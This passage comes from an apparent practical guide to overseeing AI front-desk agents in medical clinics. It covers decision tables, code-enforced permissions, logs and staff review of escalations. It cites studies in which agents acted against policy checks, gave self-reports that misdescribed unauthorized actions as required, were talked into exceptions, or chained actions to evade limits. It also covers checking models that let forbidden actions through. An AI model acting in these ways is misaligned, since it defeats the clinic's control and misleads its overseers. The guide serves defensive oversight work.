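Cao then looked at how GPT-5 and two other models had handled the tasks, with four attempts each. Seven of the airline's 50 tasks depended on an unclear clause. The models completed 37% of those seven and 51% of the rest, and their results on the seven also varied more from one attempt to the next. The lower score is partly due to the test accepting only one reading of each clause. The inconsistency matters more to a clinic, where two patients with the same request could get different answers.

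The store's policy also had gaps, but they did no damage. Once an agent had changed an order, the software blocked any further change, however the agent interpreted the policy. The store's rules were also simpler than the airline's, so Cao can't say how much of the difference came from the software.

A flowchart shows the order of steps better than prose does. On a booking call, the agent has to identify the caller, listen for an emergency, find a slot, read back the details and then book. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned the τ²-bench policies into flowcharts and used a second model to track each conversation and give the agent its next step. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the share of phone-company tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. For store tasks, it rose only from 60% to 61%. About half of the phone company's requirements, such as those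 for troubleshooting, have to be met in a fixed order, compared with under 4% of the store's.

Flowcharts become hard to follow when a decision depends on several facts, because every question splits each path again. A path can also stop before it reaches an outcome. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that checks agents' flowcharts for such faults. In a study of 18 flowcharts, the program found two with steps where the work silently stopped and one in which the agents could never reach the end.

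A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the authority tier for each. It doesn't show the order of steps in a call, but anyone can count its combinations and see whether one is missing. A clinic can therefore use a short flowchart for the call and a table wherever the agent needs authority to make a change.

### A table for booking requests

Three facts are enough to decide most booking requests: whether the slot is open, held or blocked, whether the visit type matches the slot, and whether the referral is in order. For a held slot to match, the patient must also belong to the group it is kept for. The referral is in order if the visit needs none or if staff have already checked the one on file. These facts give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

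Suppose the clinic's first draft has four rules:

- A. Open slot, matching visit type, referral in order: act alone.
- B. Held slot, matching visit type, referral in order: act then check.
- C. Blocked slot: approve first, by whoever manages the doctor's schedule.
- D. Referral not in order: approve first, by the referral coordinator.

The draft looks complete. Rules A and B cover one combination each, C covers four and D covers six, which adds up to 12. Writing out every combination shows that the total is misleading:

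| Slot | Visit type matches? | Referral in order? | Draft rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | A | 1 |
| Open | Yes | No | D | 4 |
| Open | No | Yes | **None** | 3 |
| Open | No | No | D | 4 |
| Held | Yes | Yes | B | 2 |
| Held | Yes | No | D | 4 |
| Held | No | Yes | **None** | 3 |
| Held | No | No | D | 4 |
| Blocked | Yes | Yes | C | 5 |
| Blocked | Yes | No | **C and D** | 4 |
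| Blocked | No | Yes | C | 5 |
| Blocked | No | No | **C and D** | 4 |

Two combinations of conditions in the draft table have no rule. If a new patient who needs 40 minutes asks for an open 20-minute follow-up slot, the agent has no instruction, and booking it would make the doctor run late. The agent should offer a slot that is long enough. If the patient still wants the short one, the agent follows a new rule and sends her request to the lead scheduler.

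In two other combinations, rules C and D conflict because they require approval from different people. If the software asks only the person who manages the schedule, the doctor may give up procedure time for a visit that the insurer then refuses to cover. The clinic can fix this by limiting rule C to requests with a referral in order, so that the referral coordinator deals with the referral first. Once she has settled it, the software looks up the request again, and a request for blocked time now falls under rule 5.

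The version that managers sign has five rules:

| Rule | Slot | Visit type matches? | Referral in order? | Tier | Who approves or checks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Yes | Yes | Act alone | Nobody (sample audits) | 1 |
| 2 | Held | Yes | Yes | Act then check | Lead scheduler | 1 |
| 3 | Open or held | No | Yes | Approve first | Lead scheduler | 2 |
| 4 | Any | Either | No | Approve first | Referral coordinator | 6 |
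| 5 | Blocked | Either | Yes | Approve first | Manager of the doctor's schedule | 2 |

The clinic could also have left the conflicting rules in place and told the software to apply the first rule that fits. Each rule's effect would then depend on the rules above it, and someone who added a row at the top could change the effect of the others without noticing. When exactly one rule fits each combination, the order of the rows doesn't matter.

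Tables grow quickly as conditions are added. One more yes-or-no condition, such as whether the date is later than the clinician wanted, doubles the 12 combinations to 24. A clinic that checks referrals only after booking needs a third referral value, "on file but unchecked," which makes 18 combinations instead of 12. Several small tables are easier to check than one large one, so a clinic might write a separate table for dates. If two tables apply to the same request, the stricter tier should apply. The search for emergency symptoms has to run before any table.

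### A table for balances

The billing table needs only four rules. It uses the agent's $15 limit from the clinic's ladder of dollar limits.

| Rule | Request | Whole balance | Two statements unpaid? | Tier | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write-off | $15.00 or less | Yes | Act then check | Biller checks the same day |
| 2 | Write-off | $15.00 or less | No | Staff only | Biller |
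| 3 | Write-off | More than $15.00 | Either | Staff only | Biller or above, by amount |
| 4 | Waiver | Any | Either | Staff only | Billing supervisor or above |

Rules 1 and 2 each cover one of the eight combinations, rule 3 covers two and rule 4 covers four. Rules 2 to 4 have the same tier but stay separate because different people decide for different reasons. Under rule 2, for example, the biller will usually let the next statement go out.

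The wording of the limit matters because "$15.00 or less" includes the $15 balance and "under $15" excludes it.

### What else the document records

Each rule needs a few facts besides its conditions and tier. An illustrative entry for the block-out rule might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Practice manager |
| Reason | The schedule may not show why the doctor closed the time |
| Approver | Manager of the doctor's schedule; lead scheduler when absent |
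| Version | 1.2, in force from January 4, 2027 |
| If no rule applies | Escalate to the lead scheduler |
| Test cases | Noon Thursday, closed for procedures; 8 a.m. urgent slot, before and after it opens |

Each rule has an owner, who decides when it changes, and a stated reason, which a later manager can use to judge whether the rule is still needed. The document lists approvers by role, since people leave and take vacations, and a separate list shows who currently fills each role. The version number lets staff judge an old booking by the rules in force when the agent made it.

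Even a table that covers every expected case needs a default rule, because the scheduling software may return a status that nobody planned for, such as "tentative." The default sends the request to a person. If the same kind of request keeps falling to the default, the table needs a new rule.

The clinic should fix the rule rather than the single case that exposed the problem. Cao describes a later version of the customer-service test in which the airline tasks were corrected one by one. In one corrected task, a customer could upgrade a ticket to change the flight, but in another the same maneuver was not allowed, though one sentence in the policy would have settled both.

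The test cases should cover every combination in the table and both sides of every limit, such as $15.00 and $15.01. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends testing requests that violate each item of the policy, along with requests that comply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives some customer service violations that can be used as tests, including refunding more than the customer paid and granting access to an account based only on a name.

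Staff should rerun all the cases after any change to the table, the agent's instructions, the model or the scheduling software. Even a change meant to allow more can break something that used to work. In an example from *Agenra* (2026), widening a permission raised the number of allowed action sequences from 11 to 15 but broke one of the original 11. A test that looked only for newly forbidden or newly allowed actions could miss the broken sequence.

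Looking up a row in the decision table gives the same answer every time, so one test run per case is enough. The agent's conversations vary, so each scripted call needs several runs.

### From a proposed action to a changed record

In software, a booking goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, with the patient, the slot and the visit type.
2. A program outside the language model reads the relevant facts from the clinic's records and finds the rule that applies.
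3. The program makes the change, puts it in the approver's queue or passes the request to staff, depending on the tier.
4. If it made a change, the program reads the record again to confirm it. Only then may the agent tell the caller that she has a booking.
5. The program logs what happened.

The program should take its facts from the records rather than the agent's summary wherever it can. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) gives an example from insurance, where a policy sends any application with three or more exceptions to a senior person. An application starts with four. Three automated steps each remove one exception for a defensible reason, so only one is left at the final check and nobody senior reviews the application. Similarly, if the agent labels a new patient's visit a follow-up, the visit type matches a 20-minute slot and rule 1 lets the agent book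 it. The program can prevent this by checking the patient's record for earlier visits. It can't check what the caller said about her knee, so the sample audits still matter.

The agent's login should lack the rights for anything above its tier. For example, the agent can create a booking in an open slot but can't override a block-out or edit a doctor's hours, even if the checking program has a fault. When a proposal needs approval, the approver makes the change under her own login, so the record shows who decided.

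Some software has only broad permissions. A single right to "post adjustments", for example, might cover contractual adjustments, $15 write-offs and $400 waivers. In that case, the agent should have no posting rights, and the checking program can post small write-offs under a separate login. This is a weaker safeguard because only the checking program enforces the $15 limit, so the biller's same-day check becomes more important.

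The clinic also has to decide what happens when the checking program crashes or can't read the schedule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let actions through in that case, to avoid blocking legitimate ones during their experiment. A clinic should instead escalate them to staff, even though this gives staff more work during an outage.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

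Putting the table in the agent's prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each call, greatly improves compliance but doesn't guarantee it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes built to provoke forbidden actions. The model took a forbidden action in over 98% of episodes without the policy in its instructions and in 13% to 15% with it. Ordinary callers make less demanding requests, so the rate in a clinic would probably be much lower.

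Adding a second model to check the first didn't solve the problem. Three checking models that hadn't been trained for the job let through 10% to 17% of the forbidden actions, and one that had been trained for it let through about 8%.

Agents can break a rule even when they know it and have the facts to apply it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long policy documents, found that they frequently ran a required check and then acted against its result. Others skipped the check and proceeded as if it had passed. Callers can also talk agents into exceptions, because everything in the conversation can influence a model's response, including what the caller says. If the agent's login lacks override rights, the software blocks the exception regardless of what was said.

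Counts of policy violations can make agents look worse than they are. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found at least one violation in 123 of 164 customer-service runs by one small open model and in 151 of 163 by another. But the policies also covered how the agents should communicate, so many of the violations may not have changed any record. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken procedures in runs that had received perfect scores. In the runs by a Claude model, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which a clinic might not mind. A clinic would mind a skipped identity check, but a perfect final record wouldn't reveal that either.

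For the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues more usefully report both how often GPT-5.4 correctly handled forbidden requests and how often it completed permitted changes.

| Setup | Forbidden, average run | Forbidden, all four runs | Permitted, average run | Permitted, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 86.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Fixed checks in code | 96.9% | 87.5% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
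| Second model checks each change | 100% | 100% | 44.2% | 19.2% |
| Second model guides each step | 97.9% | 91.7% | 58.7% | 34.6% |

When the policy was only in the prompt, the agent mishandled about one forbidden request in seven. The fixed checks caught most of those errors but also halved the share of permitted changes on an average run. The second model let through fewer forbidden actions in the airline test than the checking models did in the episodes built to provoke violations, though the airline test has only 24 forbidden tasks. The guide in the last row intercepts the first unauthorized change after each customer message but would let an immediate repeat through, so it isn't a hard barrier.

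Checks in code are therefore worth having, but someone has to check them too. Reddy and colleagues added four checks to an airline agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without them, 78% of the agent's failures left a wrong record with no error message to warn the airline or the customer. The checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second, larger set of runs showed the same gain. When a check blocked an action, it gave the agent a reason so the agent could try something else. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

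Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a ticket was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 actions, all of them real violations. Only 5% of the actions blocked by another check were real violations. A clinic should read a sample of blocked requests for each rule, because a faulty check might otherwise block patients' valid requests for months.

### Caps, combined actions and duplicates

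A limit on single actions should also come with a cap on their total. With a limit of $50 per write-off, four write-offs can still take $200 off one patient's account. In a similar example from Kurady and colleagues, an agent makes three $90 purchases, each within its $100 limit, but together they exceed a daily limit of $250. They point out that no improvement to a check on single purchases would catch this, because detecting it requires information about the earlier purchases.

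The program has to keep a running total outside the agent's memory and add each proposed amount to it before checking the cap. With a $50 cap per patient over 12 months, a first $50 write-off passes and a second, which would bring the total to $100, goes to a biller. The 12 months should run back from the day of the request. If the cap resets every January, the agent can write off $50 on December 31 and another $50 the next day. The program also has to handle requests for the same account one at a time. Otherwise, it could check two requests against a total of zero and approve both.

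Sometimes the amount changes after the check. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with $210,000 of past losses, which passes a check against a $250,000 limit. A later document adds $75,000, and nobody repeats the check. A clinic has the same problem if its agent writes off a $15 balance at noon and the insurer's payment notice that evening adds $120 to the patient's share for the same visit. The program should block write-offs while a claim for the visit is still open.

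The program also needs a record of earlier actions to detect when an agent combines them to get around a limit. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to move a visit by more than seven days could cancel it and book another three weeks later. The program can treat a cancellation and a new booking for the same follow-up order as a single move, so that the seven-day limit applies.

Duplicates usually come from technical faults. The agent sends a booking or a refund, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent tries again. If each request has its own number and a retry reuses it, the program can recognize the second attempt and return the first result instead of refunding the patient twice. The program should also check for a second booking with the same doctor in the same week, in case the patient called back because she wasn't sure the first call had worked.

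The document should state whether failed attempts count toward a cap. One of the two gaps Cao found in the store's policy was that it let an agent change an order only "once" without stating whether a failed attempt used up that change.

### Identity and proxies

The table assumes that the caller has the right to make the request. The program, rather than the agent, should check her answers to identity questions against the record and decide whether she passes, because an agent might accept a nearly correct answer from someone who sounds confident. The clinic can require more proof for riskier requests. A name, a date of birth and a phone number might be enough to book a visit, while changing the phone number on file could require a code sent to the old one. Otherwise, an impostor could change the number and then receive every later code.

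Many callers are proxies, people who act for a patient, such as a parent or an adult daughter. The program must check who the caller is and what they may do for this patient. A proxy record could allow a daughter to book and move visits but not to discuss bills, and it should have an end date. A parent can usually book for a young child, but state law may keep some of a teenager's visits private from her parents. If there is no proxy record, the agent can take a message without confirming that the person they ask about is a patient.

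*Agentic-AI Healthcare* (Shehab, 2025) describes a research prototype whose appointment agent is instructed to treat unclear identity as no authorization and not to infer authority from an assertive tone. The agent only converts the request into a fixed format and never accesses the database, so proposing an action is separate from carrying it out. However, the identity rule is still an instruction to a model, and Shehab gives no results on how often the agent follows it.

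### Checking that the appointment exists

If an agent tells a patient that she has an appointment on Thursday, she will come on Thursday, whether or not the agent booked it. Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents to health systems, reports how often its Polaris agent tells patients they have appointments that it hasn't booked. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), by the company's researchers, calls this error a hallucinated appointment.

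Polaris uses several verifiers, some of which are fixed rules and others models. During the call, they check that a proposed appointment exists in the scheduling system and correct the agent if it doesn't. The agent told patients about a nonexistent booking in 0.49% of the audited interactions without these verifiers and in 0.13% with them. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, a second set of verifiers caught the remaining cases within minutes of the call, soon enough for staff to phone the patient.

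The developer measured these rates itself. It says only that it audited "thousands" of scheduling interactions, without explaining how it chose them or who judged them. For another function, filling in forms, the same paper reports that people reviewed a random 2.5% of calls. If the scheduling audit had covered 3,000 interactions with the verifiers on, 0.13% would be about four cases, and a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably.

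The rates also cover only one kind of error. Both this check and CareConnect's validation would pass a booking on the wrong Friday, because the booking exists in the scheduling system. Still, checking that the record exists takes little work, and a clinic can require it of any vendor. The agent shouldn't be able to say "You're booked" until the scheduling system has returned a confirmation number.

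### Logs and the off switch

The log should contain the agent's proposal, the facts the program read, the rule and table version it applied, the result, any approver and the time. The program has to write the log because *HANDBOOK.md* found that the agents' own reports were the least reliable part of the record. They were detailed and well organized, but some described an unauthorized action as required by policy.

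Each action also needs its own number in the log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) searched the records of 1,980 customer-service runs for policy violations. Most records reused numbers for different actions, so the first search matched some actions with the wrong results. Correcting this raised the count of violations of a $100 limit on charges and refunds from 64 to 79. A clinic with the same fault in its log would undercount its agent's errors.

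Each log entry in Shehab's prototype depends mathematically on the one before, so anyone who checks the log can tell if somebody has altered an old entry. A small practice can get most of the benefit by keeping the log where neither the agent nor the people who approve its actions can edit it.

The off switch should disable the agent's login as well as the phone line. If staff only redirect the calls, the agent may still be working through a waiting list or a queue of refunds. Separate switches for each kind of action let a clinic stop write-offs without losing its phone bookings. Anyone at the front desk should be able to turn the agent off, but only the owner of the rules should be able to turn it back on. The clinic also needs to plan who will answer the phones, finish the queued requests, and check the changes the agent made just before it stopped.

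### When the caller is an AI agent

Some callers are now software too. In August 2026, the online booking company Zocdoc announced that adults in the United States could find and book visits through Google's Gemini app (Zocdoc, 2026). In October it opened its platform to other AI agents. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that these agents must register and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel a visit. Zocdoc says traffic from AI agents has grown nearly 30-fold since July but doesn't give the starting number. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant Muse became able to book visits and check deductibles through Zocdoc in December.

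A practice may already be taking bookings from patients' AI agents without having decided to, because Zocdoc enabled its existing providers for Gemini automatically. A clinic that uses Zocdoc should check which visit types it offers there, since those settings now determine what a patient's agent can book.

Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, says that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A small practice may not manage either, because it can't easily build an agent for its patients, and a patient's agent is difficult to block on the phone when it may sound like any other caller. Some patients who rely on an agent may also be unable to make the call themselves, for instance because of a disability.

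The simplest approach is to treat a patient's agent as a proxy. It needs the patient's recorded consent for each kind of request, and its requests follow the same tiers as any other caller's. It may book an open slot, but a request for a block-out goes to the doctor's schedule manager. If the clinic can't verify the consent, the clinic's agent should contact the patient at the number on file before changing anything.

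Reading back the appointment details protects the patient less when her software agent confirms them instead of her. The clinic should text the full date, time and doctor to the patient herself and let her cancel by reply. It should also limit how many future visits a patient can hold with the same specialty, since an agent can book three slots in a minute and cancel two the night before. An agent can also repeat a request for an exception all day, but if the clinic's software lacks permission to grant it, the request will be refused every time.

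## Passing decisions to staff and getting a real review

An escalation passes a request from the agent to a person, either for approval or to handle entirely. The agent escalates some requests because the decision tables require it, but calls also go wrong in ways the tables don't cover. Escalating a request to the right person makes it safer only if she has the facts and the time to judge it.

### What triggers an escalation

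Clinics can use four kinds of trigger, and each has a blind spot:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The caller wants Thursday at noon, which the doctor has closed | Requests the agent has mislabeled |
| A failed check | The scheduling system returns no confirmation number | Errors that leave a valid record, such as a booking on the wrong Friday |
| The agent's uncertainty | The agent can't tell which of two doctors the caller means | Mistakes the agent makes confidently |
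| The caller's request | "Let me talk to someone" | Errors the caller doesn't notice |

A program outside the language model applies the first two, so they work the same way on every call. Failed checks should include repeated failures, such as a caller saying twice that the agent read back the wrong details. A person should then take over, because a third attempt will probably go no better.

A caller shouldn't need a reason to get a person. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a Florida practice whose callers could ask for a human at any point and always got one. The same rules apply after the transfer, so a receptionist who takes over the call still has to ask the doctor's schedule manager about a block-out.

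Using an agent's uncertainty to trigger staff review can catch problems the clinic didn't foresee, but it can also miss many errors, as a hospital trial in China shows. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models tend to overestimate their own accuracy.

### The nurse–chatbot trial

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 reports, only four of which evaluated a system in actual patient care. One was a randomized trial of a talking chatbot at a hospital's outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. Erping Long and Yulan Nie led the trial in Shenzhen. Its protocol and detailed results are in the supplement to *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024).

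Patients in one group spoke their questions into a microphone, and the chatbot answered aloud. They asked things like where to get a blood test or which department treats a swollen foot. A nurse reviewed and corrected a reply only if the system raised an alert. In the other group, nurses answered every question face to face.

The researchers later identified 40 replies in the chatbot group that were uncertain or potentially harmful. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

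| | Doubtful reply | Sound reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| No alert | 6 | 1,038 | 1,044 |
| Total | 40 | 1,040 | 1,080 |

The alert caught 34 of the 40 doubtful replies, or 85%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The catch rate is more useful than the alert's overall accuracy of 99.3%, because so few replies were doubtful that a system that never raised an alert would have been right about 96.3% of all replies.

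Six misses in 1,080 conversations is one in 180. At that rate, a practice with 450 calls a day would have two or three doubtful replies a day that staff never heard about.

The supplement lists phrases that indicated uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" and "I cannot furnish real-time data." An answer can be wrong without containing any of them. In one example, a parent reported that a wheezing child suddenly had trouble breathing. The nurse sent the family straight to the emergency department and offered to warn the staff there. The chatbot first suggested the pediatric department on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end. Its reply got the lowest safety score but contained none of the listed phrases. The researchers don't say whether the alert caught this reply.

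Patients in the chatbot group were more satisfied, at 3.91 out of 5 compared with 3.39. El Arab and colleagues advise caution about this comparison. The same 20 nurses rotated between the groups every four hours, and the analysis apparently didn't account for differences between nurses or shifts. The trial also didn't measure what happened to patients afterwards or whether the nurses had less work overall.

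The chatbot is also old. One of its stock phrases dates the end of its training data to January 2022, and newer models may signal doubt better. It only answered questions, whereas a scheduling agent can make a wrong booking. A clinic should therefore let an agent's uncertainty trigger extra escalations, but never let its confidence cancel a required one. For example, the agent still has to ask about the block-out even if it reports high confidence that the doctor won't mind.

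### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only "Approve booking for Thursday, 12:00?" has little to go on except trust in the agent. She needs the request, the proposed change, the rule that stopped it, the facts with their sources, and the alternatives. For the knee patient's request, the screen might look like this (all details are illustrative):

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
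| Request | "Could I come Thursday at noon? I can't get away from work otherwise." |
| Proposed change | Book a 20-minute visit with Dr. Lee on Thursday, January 14, at 12:00 |
| Rule that stopped it | Rule 5: blocked time needs approval from the schedule manager |
| Facts and sources | Time closed for procedures (schedule); visit due by January 22 (Dr. Lee's order); can't leave work (patient, unverified) |
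| Alternatives | Open slots on Thursday at 4:40 and Friday at 12:20 |
| Decide by | 3 p.m. today |

The sources separate what the clinic's records show from what the caller said. The alternatives give the reviewer options besides yes and no. Friday at 12:20 is also in the patient's lunch hour, so it might suit her without taking time from procedures.

The program fills in the facts from the records, as it does when it looks up a rule. Any summary by the agent belongs at the bottom of the screen, because a reviewer who reads a confident summary first may look at the records only to confirm it.

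For a staff-only decision such as the $400 waiver, the screen leaves out the proposed change. The biller sees the request, the balance, the clinic's income scale and the patient's documents. She should have to open the pay stub itself, because a line reading "proof of income: received" doesn't show whose income it proves.

The facts can change while a request waits for review. A patient may pay part of her balance, or someone else may take the doctor's last open morning slot. The program should read the records again when the reviewer accepts the request. If anything relevant has changed, the reviewer gets the updated request and decides again.

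### What the patient hears while she waits

The caller should know before she hangs up that nothing has changed yet, who will decide, and when she will hear back. The agent could tell her, "You don't have Thursday at noon yet. The person who manages Dr. Lee's schedule will decide by 3 p.m. today, and we'll text you either way." It shouldn't add that such requests usually go through, because she may then arrange her day around the visit.

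The agent can often make the wait less risky by booking an open slot as a fallback. The knee patient can take Friday at 12:20 while the schedule manager decides about Thursday. If the manager accepts Thursday, the agent moves her, and otherwise she keeps the Friday visit.

Every kind of request needs a deadline and a plan for when nobody meets it. The limits below are illustrative.

| Request | Longest wait | If nobody decides |
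|---|---|---|
| Speak to a person during opening hours | Two minutes on hold | The agent arranges a callback within the hour |
| Book into a block-out | Two working hours | A backup approver gets two more hours, then the patient keeps her fallback slot |
| Move a visit past the clinician's date | End of the working day | The old visit stays, and the covering clinician gets the request |
| Waive a balance | Five working days | The clinic sends no more statements, and the practice manager gets the request |
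| Appeal a denied claim | Ten working days before the insurer's deadline | The billing manager gets a daily reminder until somebody decides |

The deadline for a block-out also has to fall well before the visit, so a same-afternoon request needs a phone call to the schedule manager.

An unanswered request must never count as approved. Some approval software lets a request through if nobody objects in time, which saves staff from answering routine ones. But requests go unanswered mostly when staff are busiest or away, so more changes would go through unreviewed at those times. The log would also make it look as if someone had approved a change that nobody had looked at. And callers, or their AI agents, could learn that requests made late on a Friday tend to succeed.

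Treating silence as a refusal is usually safer because the schedule and the account stay as they were. It fails when doing nothing causes harm, as when the clinic loses an appeal by missing the deadline. Those requests have to go to progressively more senior staff until someone decides.

Changes in the act-then-check tier take effect before staff review them, so they stay in place if no one responds. If staff haven't checked yesterday's write-offs by noon, the program should stop the agent from making new ones until staff catch up.

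### Evenings and weekends

An agent can answer the phone at any hour, but staff can approve its requests only when they are working. At the neurology practice, the agent answered around the clock and staff completed the bookings, so a patient who called on a Saturday presumably got a prompt answer but had to wait for staff to book her appointment.

An agent with authority over open slots can confirm a booking immediately, even at night. Changes in the act-then-check tier need more care out of hours because no staff are there to check them. On Saturday, the agent can move a visit from one Thursday to the next, since staff can review the move on Monday. It shouldn't move a visit from Monday at 8 a.m., because the original slot would pass before staff could review the change. A simple rule is to allow such changes out of hours only if staff will have at least half a working day to check them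 before the earlier of the old and new appointment times.

Approve-first requests that arrive after hours wait until the next working morning. The clinic should count their deadlines in working hours and have the agent give the caller the actual day and time, because someone calling on a Saturday night could take "within two hours" to mean that night. Callers with symptoms can't wait and need the on-call nurse line.

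The requests then arrive together. If, for example, 60 have accumulated by Monday and each takes five minutes, the clinic starts the week with five hours of extra work. It should schedule someone for that work, especially since Monday's own calls come in at the same time.

### How many staff the escalations need

Espinosa and colleagues, who work at the neurology practice they studied, give figures for estimating the workload. The practice has three neurologists and four advanced practice providers and reports 400 to 500 incoming calls a day. In March 2026, it began sending all of them first to Freed Front Desk, a commercial agent. Two reviewers later sorted 837 calls from May and June by type and estimated how many the agent could handle without a person.

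| Type of call | Share of calls | Share the agent could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 45.2% | 60–70% |
| Prescriptions | 15.5% | 50–60% |
| Directions, contact details and fax numbers | 13.5% | 90–100% |
| Medical records | 6.6% | 40–50% |
| Information about providers | 5.0% | 70–80% |
| Insurance | 4.4% | 40–50% |
| Urgent clinical calls | 1.4% | 10%, for sorting only |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 30–40% |

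Overall, they judged that the agent could handle 50% to 65% of calls and that 35% to 50% would need staff.

At 450 calls a day, 35% is about 158 calls and 50% is 225. If we assume, for illustration, that each call takes a staff member five minutes, the work comes to 13 to 19 hours a day. Two people could just about cover the lower figure, but the upper one needs three, allowing for breaks.

The daily total doesn't show the workload in busy hours. Suppose a fifth of the day's calls, 90 of them, come between 9 and 10 a.m. Between 32 and 45 of those callers would need a person, which is roughly three to four hours of staff work in one hour. A clinic with two people at the desk would have to let some callers wait or arrange callbacks.

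The five minutes may also be too low for requests that need careful reading. El Arab and colleagues describe another system that phoned patients before medical procedures, where a nurse reviewed and signed off every call. Its researchers used the times of the nurses' sign-offs to estimate that each report took 8.9 minutes of nursing time. The estimate is rough because they left out gaps of 40 minutes or more. At 8.9 minutes each, reviewing the neurology practice's calls would take 23 to 33 hours of staff time a day.

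The estimate of 35% to 50% is the reviewers' untested judgment of what the agent could do with full connections to the health record, scheduling, pharmacy and billing systems. During the study, the agent had no access to the health record and staff finished the bookings, so even a call it handled well could leave work for a person. Espinosa and colleagues put the share of calls automated at the time at 40% to 50%, which leaves 50% to 60% for staff.

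Their call volume is harder to reconcile. The agent's system logged 5,484 "encounters" in 86 days, or about 64 a day. At 450 calls a day, the total would be almost 39,000, or about 27,000 if the phones rang only on weekdays. An encounter can be a call or a thread of messages, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap.

Handling 64 calls a day would take only about two to three hours of staff time. Before cutting any staff, a clinic should get the number of calls from its own phone records, then time a week of real escalations.

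The practice reports that its queue of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to under 10 and that it resolved over 90% of requests the same day, up from under half. That suggests its staff kept up with the calls the agent passed on. The practice estimates that it needs three full-time staff with the agent and would need eight without it. The study had no comparison practice and didn't check whether patients who asked for a visit had one. The practice found no urgent cases that the agent had missed, but it didn't set out to measure safety formally.

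### Budgeting for oversight

Staff also need time for work that no caller asks for, such as checking bookings and reviewing calls that went badly. TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?* describes how Astrana Health, a California company that runs medical practices, divides work between AI agents and people. The agents answer calls, book and move visits, and handle general questions. People take over when a request becomes too complex or the patient asks for them.

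The agents come from Third Way Health, a vendor in which Astrana owns a stake. Frederik Mueller, Third Way's co-founder and chief executive, says many tasks need both an agent and a person. For example, when the agent books a next-day visit, a staff member tells the doctor through the doctor's preferred channel. Mueller leaves exceptions to payment policy to people, along with calls that depend on trust, such as persuading a hesitant patient to come for a yearly check-up.

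Mueller says that practices turn to AI because they are short of staff, but then "don't have enough staff budgeted to review AI." Third Way sells a solution in which its own team confirms that bookings exist, reviews calls that went badly, and tests whether the agent follows a practice's procedures after they change.

In a survey for Third Way of 200 executives at American practices, 59% said the continuing need for human backup was a challenge of front-office AI. Only 7% described their practices as fully staffed and stable. All the practices had at least 50 medical professionals, so the survey provides little evidence about small clinics. The survey also helps Third Way's sales, but Mueller's point about budgets is consistent with the staffing calculation, in which people still spend hours a day on the agent's calls.

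Astrana reports about 40% more visits per provider per day since it started working with Third Way. It also improved its internal processes, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agent. Astrana has a stake in Third Way, which gives it a reason to speak well of the vendor.

A clinic can buy some of this oversight from the vendor, such as the check that a booking exists. The clinic's own staff should handle approvals, because the vendor's staff don't know why Dr. Lee closed Thursday at noon and have less reason to reject what their own product proposes.

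### Whether approval catches errors

An approval step works only if the reviewer notices bad requests. Reviewers can miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion more than the evidence supports, or approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% if 97% of the commands were fine.

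To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Accepting the request did nothing, but the firm recorded each answer.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the drop, but not why most testers missed the command even near the start. They may have trusted the agent, or cared less because the code wasn't their own.

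The testers approved commands in a test environment, and a biller who knows her patients might do much better. Anthropic ran the study to support a new default setting in which software, rather than the user, reviews each command. The software caught 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

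If a clinic's reviewers were as inattentive as these testers, having them approve a $400 waiver in advance would cost slightly more than it saved in the earlier cost test. The clinic can't assume its staff are more attentive just because they are conscientious.

### The Cigna denials

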